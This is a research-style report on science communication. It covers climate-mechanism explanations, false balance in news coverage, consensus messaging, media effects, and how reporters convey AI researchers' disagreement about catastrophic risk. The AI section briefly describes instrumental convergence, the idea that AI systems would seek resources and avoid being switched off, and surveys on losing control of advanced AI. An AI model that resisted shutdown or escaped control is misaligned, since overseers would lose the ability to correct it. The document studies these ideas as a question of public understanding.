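The basic explanation of global warming is short enough for a news story. Sunlight reaches the Earth mostly as visible light, and the Earth gives off the energy as infrared light, which people cannot see. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared light, so the energy takes longer to escape into space. When people add more of these gases, the energy escapes even more slowly, and the planet warms.

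Ranney and Clark think that knowing how global warming works helps people decide whom to believe. Readers who know only that experts say the planet is warming have little to go on when someone with impressive credentials denies it. If they also know the mechanism, they can ask which step is wrong. For example, if greenhouse gases keep the Earth warm, someone who claims that adding more is harmless has to explain why the extra gas would make no difference.

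In their first survey, Ranney and Clark asked 270 park visitors and community college students in San Diego how global warming works. Only 12 percent showed even a partial understanding by mentioning that gases in the atmosphere trap heat. Three percent named the greenhouse effect, and nobody correctly described the difference between the light that reaches Earth and the light that leaves it.

The researchers then wrote a 400-word explanation, which takes about two minutes to read, and tested it in three experiments. In one, 126 students at two universities read it. Beforehand, none of them mentioned different types of light when explaining warming. Afterwards, 59 percent correctly answered that the Earth emits infrared light. The other two experiments, one with 80 Berkeley students and one with 38 people recruited online, also tested people again several days later.

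| Group and measure | Before reading | Just after | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: knowledge of the mechanism (0–9) | 3.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Students: acceptance of global warming (1–9) | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Online group: knowledge of the mechanism (0–9) | 1.9 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Online group: acceptance of global warming (1–9) | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The students took the later tests an average of four days after reading, and the online group took them after an average of five and a half days, though ten of that group did not return. Both groups learned a lot about the mechanism, but their acceptance of global warming rose by only about a third of a point. Acceptance was already fairly high, so it had less room to grow, but it still rose much less than knowledge as a share of the possible gain. People typically made 41 percent of the possible gain in knowledge across the experiments that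 taught the mechanism. The typical gain in acceptance was 14 percent of what was possible, a figure that includes an experiment that used only statistics.

The longest test lasted 34 days. Ranney and Clark gave 63 high school students three 15-minute lessons on the mechanism of climate change. One group also estimated six climate statistics and then learned the true values. On a four-point scale, the students' knowledge rose from almost nothing to about one point. Five weeks later, the group with the statistics had kept a gain of 0.8 points and the other group had kept 0.3. Attitudes were still above their starting level, by 6 percent of the possible distance. Every student received the lessons, so the study could not measure how much attitudes might have changed without them.

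These results look more durable than those of Nyhan and colleagues, possibly because an explanation is easier to remember than a reported finding. But Ranney and Clark mostly tested students, often after only a few days. They also did not follow the explanation with an article attacking it, so we can't tell whether its effect would have lasted if participants had read one.

The last experiment showed that accurate numbers can mislead. Berkeley students learned selected statistics that obscured the long-term trend, such as the fact that the Earth cooled by 0.2°F between 1940 and 1975. Average acceptance of global warming fell from 6.5 to 6.2 among students who saw two such statistics, and was 5.9 among those who saw eight. The idea that people simply lack facts cannot explain this, because these students had gained facts and ended up further from the truth.

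### Worry based on the wrong explanation

In the San Diego survey, 80 percent of respondents accepted that global warming was happening, and 74 percent called ozone depletion a major cause, so at least 54 percent held both views.

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light from the sun. Some industrial chemicals damage it, which lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground and increases the risk of skin cancer. Global warming results mainly from gases that absorb infrared light leaving the Earth. The two problems are easy to confuse because both involve pollution of the atmosphere, and some of the chemicals that destroy ozone are also greenhouse gases. News coverage may have encouraged the confusion by mentioning the two problems together, as the Los Angeles Times did in 1988.

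Some people think a hole in the ozone layer is heating the planet. A pollster who asked them whether they were worried about climate change would not detect the mistake. The mistake may not stop them from supporting sensible measures either. Ranney and Clark found that people who accepted global warming tended to hold policy views in line with the science even when they did not understand it. The mistake matters more when people have to choose a remedy. It gives them a reason to ban the chemicals that cause the hole, but no particular reason to burn less coal. News that the ozone layer is recovering might also persuade them that the climate problem is nearly solved.

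### Whether knowledge divides people

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues found that among Americans with greater scientific literacy, people with opposed cultural values were further apart on how dangerous climate change is. This suggests that ignorance is not the main cause of disagreement about climate change, because if it were, the people who knew the most science would agree with each other the most.

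Kahan's explanation is that people use their reasoning skills to defend their group's position. Someone good with numbers is also good at finding fault with numbers they dislike. In 2013 he wrote that efforts to promote scientific literacy "can't be expected to dissipate such conflict".

Ranney and Clark call this view "stasis theory" and reject it. They point out that general scientific literacy is different from knowing how global warming works. In their San Diego survey, people who understood more of the mechanism were somewhat more likely to accept warming (a correlation of .22). They also argue that too few people understand the mechanism for a survey of the current population to show much about what would happen if many did.

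The 2012 study compared people who already differed in scientific literacy, which is another reason its result doesn't prove that teaching people science drives them apart. People with more scientific literacy may also follow politics more closely and hear more from their own party's leaders, which could drive them apart even if their scientific knowledge had no effect.

But Ranney and Clark's evidence against polarisation is also weak. In the online experiment, how conservative people were had almost no relation to how much their acceptance rose (a correlation of −.03). With only 38 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.35 to +.29, so the experiment might have failed to detect a considerably weaker effect on conservatives. Nyhan and colleagues' results are more convincing on this point because their sample was much larger and the Republicans in it also moved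 towards the science.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kahan's correlation concerns why people disagree now, while the experiments test how new information affects them. An article could move Democrats and Republicans equally far in the same direction without narrowing the gap between them. A post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project reports that believers and disbelievers in human-caused climate change differ much less in their knowledge of climate science than they would if knowledge explained their beliefs. This is good evidence that ignorance is not the main source of the divide, but the experiments suggest that explaining the science still helps a little.

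### From belief to policy

The evidence that facts change policy views is weaker. Nyhan and colleagues found that support for government action rose after people read science coverage, but other researchers have found that policy support changed little or not at all even when beliefs did. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* reports that telling people how far scientists agree about climate change changed their beliefs in the short run, but did not make them more likely to think policy action was warranted or more willing to donate real money to climate causes. Many participants also doubted what they were told about scientists' views.

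The experiment with 60 newspaper articles gave a similar result. The researchers measured sceptics' belief in the urgency of climate change, policy support, actions and donations to an environmental group, then combined the four into an index. The index rose by only 0.072 standard deviations, and most of the change came from belief. If the index is a simple average, the other three outcomes rose by about 0.02 standard deviations each.

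The experiments' results may differ because they tested different people. Sceptics who come to see warming as more urgent may still dislike taxes and regulation, whereas a broader sample includes people who already favour government action and need only a reminder of the problem. Nyhan and colleagues' larger sample would also have made a small effect easier to detect.

### What people know about AI

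Support for regulating AI can be high even when few people know about the regulation being proposed. In a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, about 90 percent wanted legal requirements for AI, but only 23 percent had heard of the EU's AI regulation, which was still a proposal (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025, *Understanding support for AI regulation*). Awareness has probably grown since the EU adopted the law in 2024.

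Even so, about 92 percent of respondents gave an opinion on whether the EU's rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. The interviewers may have described the rules first. If so, most people were judging a law they had just learned about, and their opinions could easily change with a different description.

Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which answers help predict others. They estimated how much of the variation in support for legal requirements each answer could account for. Having heard of the EU regulation accounted for 0.3 percent, and feeling well informed about AI for 0.5 percent. People's view of whether the EU's rules were adequate accounted for 32.9 percent, and their voting intention for 13.4 percent.

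Recently seeing or hearing something about AI in the media accounted for 12.3 percent. Among people who had come across such coverage, 92 percent supported legal requirements, compared with 82 percent of those who had not. This difference is consistent with an effect of the news, but people who follow the news also differ from others in age and politics, and a single survey cannot show whether the coverage or the support came first. Nearly everyone wanted some legal requirements, so there was also little disagreement for any of these answers to explain.

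Among people with no interest in information about AI, 66 percent saw it mainly as a risk, compared with 25 percent of those who were very strongly interested. This is not the pattern the deficit model might suggest. Learning about AI may reduce worry, or people who like the technology may read more about it. Fear of losing control of AI was a better predictor of support for stricter rules. Among people who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, 48 percent thought the EU's rules were not strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly disagreed.

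The answers in this analysis don't show whether someone understands how an AI system works or what could make one dangerous. How well informed people feel is a poor measure of this understanding. When Ranney and Clark gave participants accurate climate statistics, the participants' confidence in their own knowledge fell by a full point on a nine-point scale, even though they had just learned something.

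Wider research on attitudes to AI has the same gap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works published since 2011 and concluded that support for AI, or resistance to it, depends on trust in institutions and ethical concerns as well as knowledge. But artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the empirical studies, and only about 12 percent of the works used survey experiments. Researchers therefore know far less about how people respond to an explanation of how advanced AI might escape human control than about how they respond to 400 words on the greenhouse effect.

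## How reporters present agreement and disagreement among experts

Readers' beliefs about a technical risk depend partly on what they think experts believe, which they mostly learn from the news. A reporter who quotes one scientist on each side of a question gives readers the impression that the field is divided, even without saying so.

### How balance becomes false balance

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) quotes Robert Entman's definition of balance, under which reporters present "the views of legitimate spokespersons of the conflicting sides" and give them roughly equal attention. This rule is sensible in a dispute over tax rates, because the sides want different things and readers can choose between them. It is less suited to a question of fact, such as whether carbon dioxide warms the planet, because one side can be wrong.

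Reporters often apply the rule to factual questions anyway, because they lack the time and training to settle them. The media researchers Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters called balance "a surrogate for validity checks". A reporter who can't tell which scientist is right can at least quote both correctly. But if nearly all the evidence or expert opinion is on one side, giving both sides equal space creates false balance, which misleads readers even if each quotation is accurate.

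Boykoff and Boykoff studied how four leading American newspapers covered the causes of global warming between 1988 and 2002: the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post. They found 3,543 news articles that mentioned global warming, leaving out editorials and letters, and read about every sixth one. Of these 636 articles, 340 dealt with whether humans were warming the planet. They sorted them by how much attention each gave to human causes and to the rival view that natural fluctuations could explain the warming. When both coded the same test articles separately, they agreed 93 percent of the time.

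About 53 percent of the articles gave the two views roughly equal attention. Another 35 percent mentioned both but emphasised the human contribution, which was closest to what scientists were saying. About 6 percent stressed doubts about the human contribution, and 6 percent presented only the case for it.

In 1988 and 1989, the great majority of articles in the leading American papers emphasised human causes. Balanced articles became common in 1990, as the issue became more political and a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople formed. Hashim blames false balance for the weak response to Hansen's warning, but these papers at first reported the science much as he thinks they should have.

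Boykoff and Boykoff also classed 78 percent of newspaper articles on responses to warming as balanced between voluntary and mandatory measures. They called this a bias too, because they believed scientists agreed that mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) rightly objects that this confuses what the science says with what people ought to do about it. Scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but the choice between a tax, a mandate and a voluntary scheme also depends on who should bear the costs, and readers need to hear more than one view of that. The 53 percent figure doesn't depend on this confusion, and the post accepts that the study found a real problem in how journalists described the science.

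### How industry groups used the norm

In 1998 the New York Times reported on a leaked draft plan by opponents of climate policy. Oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations had drawn it up at meetings in the American Petroleum Institute's Washington office. According to Boykoff and Boykoff, the groups proposed to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views, train them in public relations and spend $600,000 on media relations. They planned to measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

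Reporters who followed the norm of balance needed someone to quote on the other side, and the plan would have supplied people with scientific credentials. The planners therefore did not need to convince reporters that the doubters were right. This tactic is most useful when experts largely agree, because dissenters who will talk to the press are then scarce, whereas reporters can easily find both views in an evenly split field.

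The leaked plan is good evidence of what its writers intended but weaker evidence that they changed the coverage, because balanced articles had been common for eight years by then. Other groups had promoted sceptics earlier, and government officials who cited the sceptics were the most quoted sources in 1989 and 1990. A content analysis cannot separate these influences from the newspapers' own habits.

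### How far false balance has receded

McAllister, Daly and colleagues, including Maxwell Boykoff, repeated the exercise in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021) for 17 newspapers in the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. They sampled 4,856 articles from 2005 to 2019, and two people coded each one independently. In 2,662 of the articles, the coders could identify a view about what causes climate change.

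| How the article treated human-caused warming | Boykoff and Boykoff, 1988–2002 | McAllister and colleagues, 2005–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Presented it as real | 41% | 90% |
| Gave both views roughly equal weight | 53% | 6% |
| Doubted it or played it down | 6% | 4% |

The two columns are not fully comparable because the later study covered a different set of newspapers and included editorials and letters. Opinion writers usually argue for one side, which would lower the share of balanced articles even if reporting had not changed. But this could hardly explain a fall from 53 to 6 percent. The later study's three American papers, two of which were in the original study, also gave the views equal weight in about 6 percent of articles.

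The inaccurate coverage that remained was concentrated in a few conservative newspapers. Only 71 percent of articles in Canada's National Post were accurate, compared with 97 percent in the Toronto Star. The National Post played down the human causes of climate change in 20 percent of its articles and presented a false balance of views in 9 percent. Britain's Daily Mail showed almost the same pattern. Accuracy across all 17 newspapers was lowest in 2010, at 82 percent, after someone hacked and published climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia.

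McAllister and colleagues conclude that critics should stop claiming that balanced coverage of the basic science still dominates. They also note that opponents of climate policy now tend to attack specific measures instead of denying that humans cause climate change, which their coding would not detect. Another study they cite found that three American newspapers gave press releases opposing climate action about twice as much coverage as those calling for it.

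### What opposed quotations do to readers

Counting articles doesn't measure how readers interpreted them. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) points to polls in which the American public already accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. If those polls were right, false balance had not persuaded most people to reject the science. But people can accept that the planet is warming and still overestimate how much scientists disagree.

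Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether quoting experts on opposing sides makes people misjudge how much experts agree. In one experiment, 393 people each read a statement about economics and a table showing how a panel of economists had responded to it. For example, 93 percent of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules, 5 percent were uncertain and 2 percent disagreed. Koehler randomly chose some participants to also read a comment from an economist who agreed with the statement and one from an economist who disagreed.

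When the economists strongly agreed, people who read the two comments thought there was less agreement than people who saw only the table. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. Everyone saw the exact percentages, so a lack of information cannot explain the difference. On questions that divided the economists, the comments had little effect.

Koehler found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews. People who read the most positive and most negative review of each film were worse at distinguishing films that critics had largely praised from films that had divided critics. The difference was about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, and it was largest when participants had to rate each review before judging the film. This suggests that the distortion grows as people pay more attention to the quotations. News readers may well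 pay more attention to a vivid quotation than to a percentage.

One possible explanation is that people don't discount a comment enough when they know someone chose it for being unusual. Another is that seeing two sides makes people think of opinion as split in half. Koehler did not determine which caused the effect. He also deliberately avoided subjects on which people have strong views, so the effect could be smaller for climate change, where committed readers may dismiss an expert they disagree with.

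The BBC and the American broadcaster NPR tell their journalists to state where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies, which is called weight-of-evidence reporting. Koehler's tables were an unusually precise version of this, but the quotations still distorted people's estimates. Earlier studies that he cites found that such statements reduce the distortion, and that a number works better next to a photograph of scientists who hold the majority view. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes an experiment in which readers who saw a statement about the expert consensus gave less weight to people who denied climate change. Together, the experiments suggest that stating the weight of evidence reduces the effect of quoting a dissenter but does not fully cancel it.

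### Whether perceived agreement leads to support

Correcting people's estimates of expert agreement might also change what they think about the problem itself. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues proposed this in the gateway belief model, which has four steps:

1. A consensus message, such as "97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening", raises people's estimates of how far scientists agree.
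2. People who perceive more agreement believe more strongly that climate change is real and that humans cause it.
3. People who believe this more strongly worry more.
4. Stronger belief and greater worry increase support for public action.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov et al., 2024) measured the effect of a consensus message on each of these outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 10,527 people to read the 97 percent message, an expanded version of it or an unrelated control message. Before reading the messages, participants thought on average that 85 percent of scientists agreed. The table gives the effects of the 97 percent message in standard deviations.

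| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans are its main cause | 0.10 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

An effect of 0.47 moves a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 68th percentile, an effect of 0.10 to about the 54th, and an effect of 0.02 to about the 51st. The researchers found moderate evidence that the message increased worry and weak evidence that it had no effect on support for action. The expanded message added that 88 percent of experts considered climate change a crisis, but this did not make people any more worried or supportive of action.

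The results fit earlier research. Većkalov and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. These found that consensus messages had a moderate effect on perceived agreement and a small effect on belief and worry. One also examined a wider range of climate messages and found no effect on support for public action.

Kahan, who argues that people's group loyalties shape their views on climate change, criticised the model on these grounds in 2017. He reanalysed data from an early test and reported that people who saw a consensus message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or support for action. The model's defenders replied that it predicts an indirect effect, in which the message changes how much people think experts agree, and this gradually changes their beliefs and support. Some studies, mostly in the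 United States, have found this indirect effect, and a few have found a direct effect on support.

The 27-country experiment cannot settle this dispute. Većkalov and colleagues did not measure all of the participants' beliefs before the message, so they could not trace the steps from one belief to the next. They found effects of 0.47 on perceived agreement, 0.10 on belief in human causes and 0.02 on support. These figures fit a chain in which each change produces one about a fifth as large in the next step, but they also fit a message that changes people's estimates and beliefs without affecting support. With about 3,500 people in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish an effect of 0.02 from zero. Under either explanation, one article about the consensus would add little or nothing to support for a climate law.

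Defenders of consensus messaging have a stronger case on polarisation. In the experiment, conservatives and people who distrust climate scientists corrected their estimates of the consensus slightly more than others did, probably because they had started further from the truth. If motivated cognition were a strong barrier, the message should have failed or backfired with these groups. Group loyalty may still matter, since signals from party leaders could explain much of the divide over climate policy.

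The researchers recruited participants largely through social media, and 68 percent had a university degree, so they were not typical of their countries. Their estimates were already fairly accurate, so the message might have a larger effect on people who know less. But participants who were already familiar with the message responded to it less, so its effect may shrink with repetition.

### What experts on AI disagree about

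Reporters who write about catastrophic risk from AI have no equivalent of the 97 percent figure for agreement among climate scientists. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that the subject dominated the news in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Another researcher at the company, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent. The presenter of the BBC's Newsnight replied "Wow. Oh my god" when the Nobel prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton told the programme that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

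The news site Zeteo published a pair of essays. Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, argued that the threat was real. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that readers should treat the industry's warnings with caution. Such a pairing may be false balance, depending on how expert opinion is distributed, which readers cannot learn from two essays.

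In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About 15 percent, or 2,778 people, responded. One question asked for the probability of advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within the next 100 years.

The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority of much higher answers pulled the mean up to 14.4 percent. When the researchers asked instead about catastrophe resulting from a failure to control advanced AI, the median was 10 percent. Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause a catastrophe, so the second median should have been no higher than the first, which covered every cause. The higher figure suggests that many respondents did not have a settled number in mind. Depending on the question,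 between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10 percent.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of these, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. This idea is central to many arguments for the risk, so some experts may accept or reject those arguments without knowing them well.

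From these surveys, a reporter can write that many AI researchers take the risk of catastrophe seriously and disagree widely about how large it is. The surveys do not support dismissing the worry as the view of a few eccentrics, or claiming that "experts agree" AI will probably destroy humanity, since most respondents gave much lower odds than that.

A reporter also can't treat the median as a measurement of the risk. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the danger of AI killing humanity is "completely unquantifiable" and that a percentage only makes a guess look mathematical. This goes too far, because a number at least shows whether someone considers an outcome remote or likely, which words such as "serious risk" do not. But the argument identifies an important difference from climate science, where the 97 percent figure summarises agreement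 about a physical finding that scientists have tested in many ways. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against past cases.

The low response rate is another reason for caution. The 38 to 51 percent of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe were only about 6 to 8 percent of everyone Grace and colleagues invited. Those who didn't answer may hold similar views, but people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey took place nearly three years before the events of summer 2026, so it can't show what researchers think now.

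People also disagree about who counts as an expert. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Prospect quotes, complains about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Prospect's writer argues that the media believe people inside the AI industry too readily and push its critics into a "sceptics box". Knowing how to build an AI system helps in judging what it might do, but forecasting its effects on humanity also takes knowledge of institutions, security and the history of technology, which machine learning researchers may not have. A survey of these researchers cannot establish how much weight to give experts in other fields.

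### One survey reported in three ways

A reporter could present Grace and colleagues' findings accurately and still give readers very different impressions.

| Form | What the article might say | What readers might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The median AI researcher who responded put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent. | Researchers roughly agree on 5 percent. |
| Share above a threshold | More than a third of the AI researchers who responded put the chance at 10 percent or more. | Researchers generally expect a catastrophe. |
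| Opposed quotations | Hinton finds an estimate above 10 percent "not unreasonable", but the technology critic Paris Marx is sceptical. | Experts form two camps of similar size, with nobody in between. |

Reporters can shape the story most through their choice of threshold. A 10 percent threshold makes the respondents sound alarmed, while reporting the share who gave more than 50 percent would make them sound calm. Reporters who give only one threshold should explain why they chose it.

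The quotations leave out the most information, including the views of the many researchers who think a catastrophe is unlikely but possible. Marx is a podcast host whose scepticism does not represent the researchers in the lower half of the survey. In Koehler's experiment, opposed comments had little effect on perceived agreement when the experts really were divided, so a pair of opposed quotations may exaggerate disagreement less for AI than for climate change. The greater danger is that readers learn nothing about the views in between.

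A reporter could avoid most of these problems in two sentences: "In a 2023 survey, half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power within 100 years at 5 percent or less, while more than a third put it at 10 percent or more. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part." This tells readers what the researchers were asked, how widely their answers varied, and the main reason to doubt the results.

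Stating the period is especially important when the article also quotes an individual's estimate. Hubinger estimates a risk of more than 10 percent over ten years, while the survey's median is 5 percent over a century. If the article omits the periods, readers can see that Hubinger's figure is more than twice the survey's, but not that it covers a tenth of the time.

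## Whether more coverage raises public concern, and the part politicians play

The experiments on science articles and consensus messages tested how a text affects its readers. But journalists who want to build support for action need more coverage to change opinion across a whole country, including among people who rarely follow the news. Researchers can seldom test this directly because they don't control how much coverage a subject gets. King, Schneer and White came closest by persuading dozens of small American outlets to let them choose when some articles appeared.

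### An experiment with real news

In each round of the experiment in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, a coin flip decided in which of two consecutive weeks a group of outlets would publish its articles. The researchers picked weeks in which they expected similar news, so they would not have studied immigration, for example, if the president was due to speak about it in one of those weeks.

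The researchers ran 35 rounds between October 2014 and March 2016. On average, the outlets published 10.7 articles on the policy area in the chosen weeks and 7.7 in the others, so the experiment measured the effect of about three extra articles. Twitter posts on the policy area rose by 19.4 percent on the first day, and the effect had disappeared by the sixth. The total increase was 62.7 percent of a single day's volume, or 10.4 percent of the whole week's.

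This estimate is imprecise. Each round was so expensive that the researchers stopped adding rounds once the result was statistically significant. They note that a rough confidence interval would therefore run from about zero to about twice the estimate, with values near the middle most likely. Stopping at that point can also make an effect look larger than it is. The researchers ran simulations to check the risk of a false positive, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

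The researchers also estimated that the articles produced 26,720 extra page views, or about two for every extra post. Few people post about every second article they read, so many of the posts probably came from people who had seen others discussing the subject. Undercounting may explain part of the ratio, because some outlets did not share their traffic figures and the researchers think their model underestimated page views. Only about 570 of the extra posts were about the articles' specific subject, so the articles seem to have started a wider discussion of the policy area. Coverage of an emerging risk could reach people who never open the story if it starts a similar discussion.

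The researchers also examined whether posts agreed with the position the articles took. Among posts that expressed an opinion, the balance moved 2.3 percentage points towards that position. Posts on both sides increased, but those that agreed with the articles increased more. This result is weaker than the result for post volume, because it became statistically significant only when the researchers combined five or six days of data. It also does not show that anyone changed their mind, since people who already agreed could have caused the shift by speaking up.

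King and his colleagues found similar effects among Democrats and Republicans. But if the overall effect was barely distinguishable from zero, they could hardly have detected a moderate difference between the parties. The outlets included The Nation, The Progressive, Truthout and Ms. Magazine, all on the political left, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people respond to conservative outlets.

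The largest gap is that the researchers did not ask anyone how worried they were, which problems they thought most important or which policies they supported. King says in Harvard Magazine's *How news outlets have the power to change conversation* that "one journalist can really shape the national conversation". That claim goes further than the experiment, in which groups of about three outlets affected Twitter for less than a week. By the researchers' comparison, the effect was about a hundredth the size of the Twitter reaction to a new episode of the television drama *Scandal*.

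Larger outlets may have much larger effects. Posts about water quality and related issues rose by more than 300 percent for one day after the New York Times reported on research into fracking and drinking water. The researchers who measured this had chosen a time when little else was happening on the subject, but it was an informal comparison without random assignment.

### What moved concern about climate change

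Researchers have to use opinion polls to measure public concern, and polls on climate change were irregular in the early 2000s. Different companies also asked different questions, so a rise from one poll to the next could come from the wording. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) dealt with this by combining 74 surveys into a quarterly index of concern from 2002 to 2010. Its method, which the political scientist James Stimson developed, compares each question with earlier uses of the same question and merges the changes into one series. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *What Drives Public Opinion About Climate Change?* (2012), the surveys covered 84,086 people and 14 questions.

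The researchers then compared the index with five possible influences and with economic conditions, war deaths and the price of oil. One of the five was elite cues, signals from politicians, parties or other prominent figures that people use to form their views.

| Possible influence | Main measures | Relation to public concern |
|---|---|---|
| Elite cues | Democrats' statements supporting climate action; Republicans' votes against environmental measures | Among the strongest |
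| Economic conditions | Unemployment and GDP | Among the strongest |
| Media coverage | Stories on three television networks and in the New York Times, Time, Newsweek and US News & World Report | Important, but coverage itself largely followed elite cues and the economy |
| Advocacy | Climate stories in environmental and conservative magazines; New York Times mentions of the film An Inconvenient Truth | Strong for the film, otherwise weak |
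| Scientific information | Papers in the journal Science; climate stories in popular science magazines | Very weak |
| Extreme weather | Events such as droughts and heat waves | None found |

Public concern about climate change was stable until 2005, rose in 2006, peaked in 2007 and then fell back to its earlier level. Brulle and Jenkins (2012), in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, attribute part of the rise to *An Inconvenient Truth*, former vice president Al Gore's climate documentary, released in May 2006. They link the decline to Republican statements questioning the problem, as well as to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the economic collapse of 2008. Concern rose briefly in 2009 while House Democrats were pushing a climate bill, then dropped when Republicans campaigned against legislation in the Senate.

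These results are evidence against the information deficit model, since scientific information had almost no measurable relation to concern. Journalism's role also seems minor, partly because the researchers counted mentions of Gore's film in the New York Times as a measure of advocacy and stories in popular science magazines as scientific information. Counting these as media coverage too might have given the media a larger role.

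Few Americans watch speeches in Congress, so most learn about them from journalists. It is therefore also misleading to treat politicians and the news as rivals for influence. Hansen's 1988 testimony at Senator Wirth's hearing, for example, was part of a political event that could affect the wider public only if reporters covered it. If editors had ignored politicians' statements on climate change between 2002 and 2010, those statements would probably have had much less effect.

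The analysis also has only 36 data points, one for each quarter over nine years. Concern in one quarter tends to resemble concern in the previous one, so analysts often control for the earlier value and ask what explains the remaining change. When Brulle and colleagues did this, none of their factors remained statistically significant. They left the earlier value out of their main results because, according to research they cited, including it can hide real effects. This choice is defensible, but it makes their ranking of the influences less certain. Jon Krosnick, a polling expert at Stanford who was not involved in the study, praised the overall method but noted its inherent uncertainties.

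### What a path analysis assumes

In *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, Carmichael and Brulle (2017) extended the series to 2013 and used a path analysis to study how the influences affected one another. In a path analysis, researchers draw arrows from causes to effects, then estimate the strength of each arrow. They can then separate the direct effect of politicians' statements on concern from the indirect effect through media coverage.

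Suppose, for illustration, that a rise of one standard deviation in politicians' statements increases news coverage by 0.5 standard deviations, and that a rise of one standard deviation in coverage increases public concern by 0.4. The statements then indirectly raise concern by 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 standard deviations. If they also directly raise it by 0.3, their total effect is 0.5, two-fifths of which comes through news coverage.

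The estimates are reliable only if the arrows in the diagram point the right way. Speeches and coverage would be correlated whether politicians prompt climate stories or respond to them. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of floor speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, concludes that the legislative agenda on climate change adapts to news stories and outside events. The influence probably runs in both directions, so a diagram with an arrow only from politicians to journalists would attribute some of the media's effect to politicians.

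Like other time-series methods, path analysis can mislead if researchers leave out a common cause. If a major climate conference prompted speeches, news stories and public worry in the same quarter, researchers who left out the conference would attribute its effect on worry to the speeches or the stories.

Carmichael and Brulle found that elite cues, advocacy by campaign groups, weather and the economy all influenced public concern. They again found that media coverage affected concern but was largely a result of elite cues and the economy. Scientific information had no effect on concern, and the number of climate papers in the journal Nature did not predict the amount of media coverage.

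They call their conclusions initial and tentative, and say they still have too few quarters of data for robust causal claims. They also warn that their fullest model probably estimates too many things from 52 quarters, so some of its results may reflect chance features of those years. They ran simpler models as a check.

Extreme weather had no effect in the analysis that ended in 2010 but did in the one that ended in 2013, which supports their caution. Both analyses found that coverage largely followed politics and the economy, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because most of the quarters in the second analysis were also in the first.

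King and his colleagues' experiment shows that coverage can have an effect of its own. A coin flip decided when the extra articles appeared, so politicians could not have caused them, and the articles still increased discussion. But the climate studies suggest that when no researcher chooses the timing, much of the variation in coverage comes from politics and the economy.

### Party signals inside climate news

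National averages can hide opposite trends among Democrats and Republicans. In 1989, Gallup found that 67 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming. By 2016, the figures were 84 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans.

The content of climate news changed over the same period. Sedona Chinn and colleagues analyzed about 62,000 climate articles published in 11 American newspapers between 1985 and 2017, as they describe in the Center for Political Studies' *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax*. The newspapers mentioned scientists more often than politicians in the 1980s and 1990s, but this changed in the 2000s as they cited politicians more.

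Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found a similar trend in a wider range of outlets, including the Wall Street Journal and Fox News. They summarise their research in *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that often criticises mainstream environmentalism. Their 2018 content analysis found politicians in about a quarter of climate coverage around the time of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions, and in more than half by 2014. People and groups who denied climate science never appeared in more than 25 percent of articles between 1984 and 2014.

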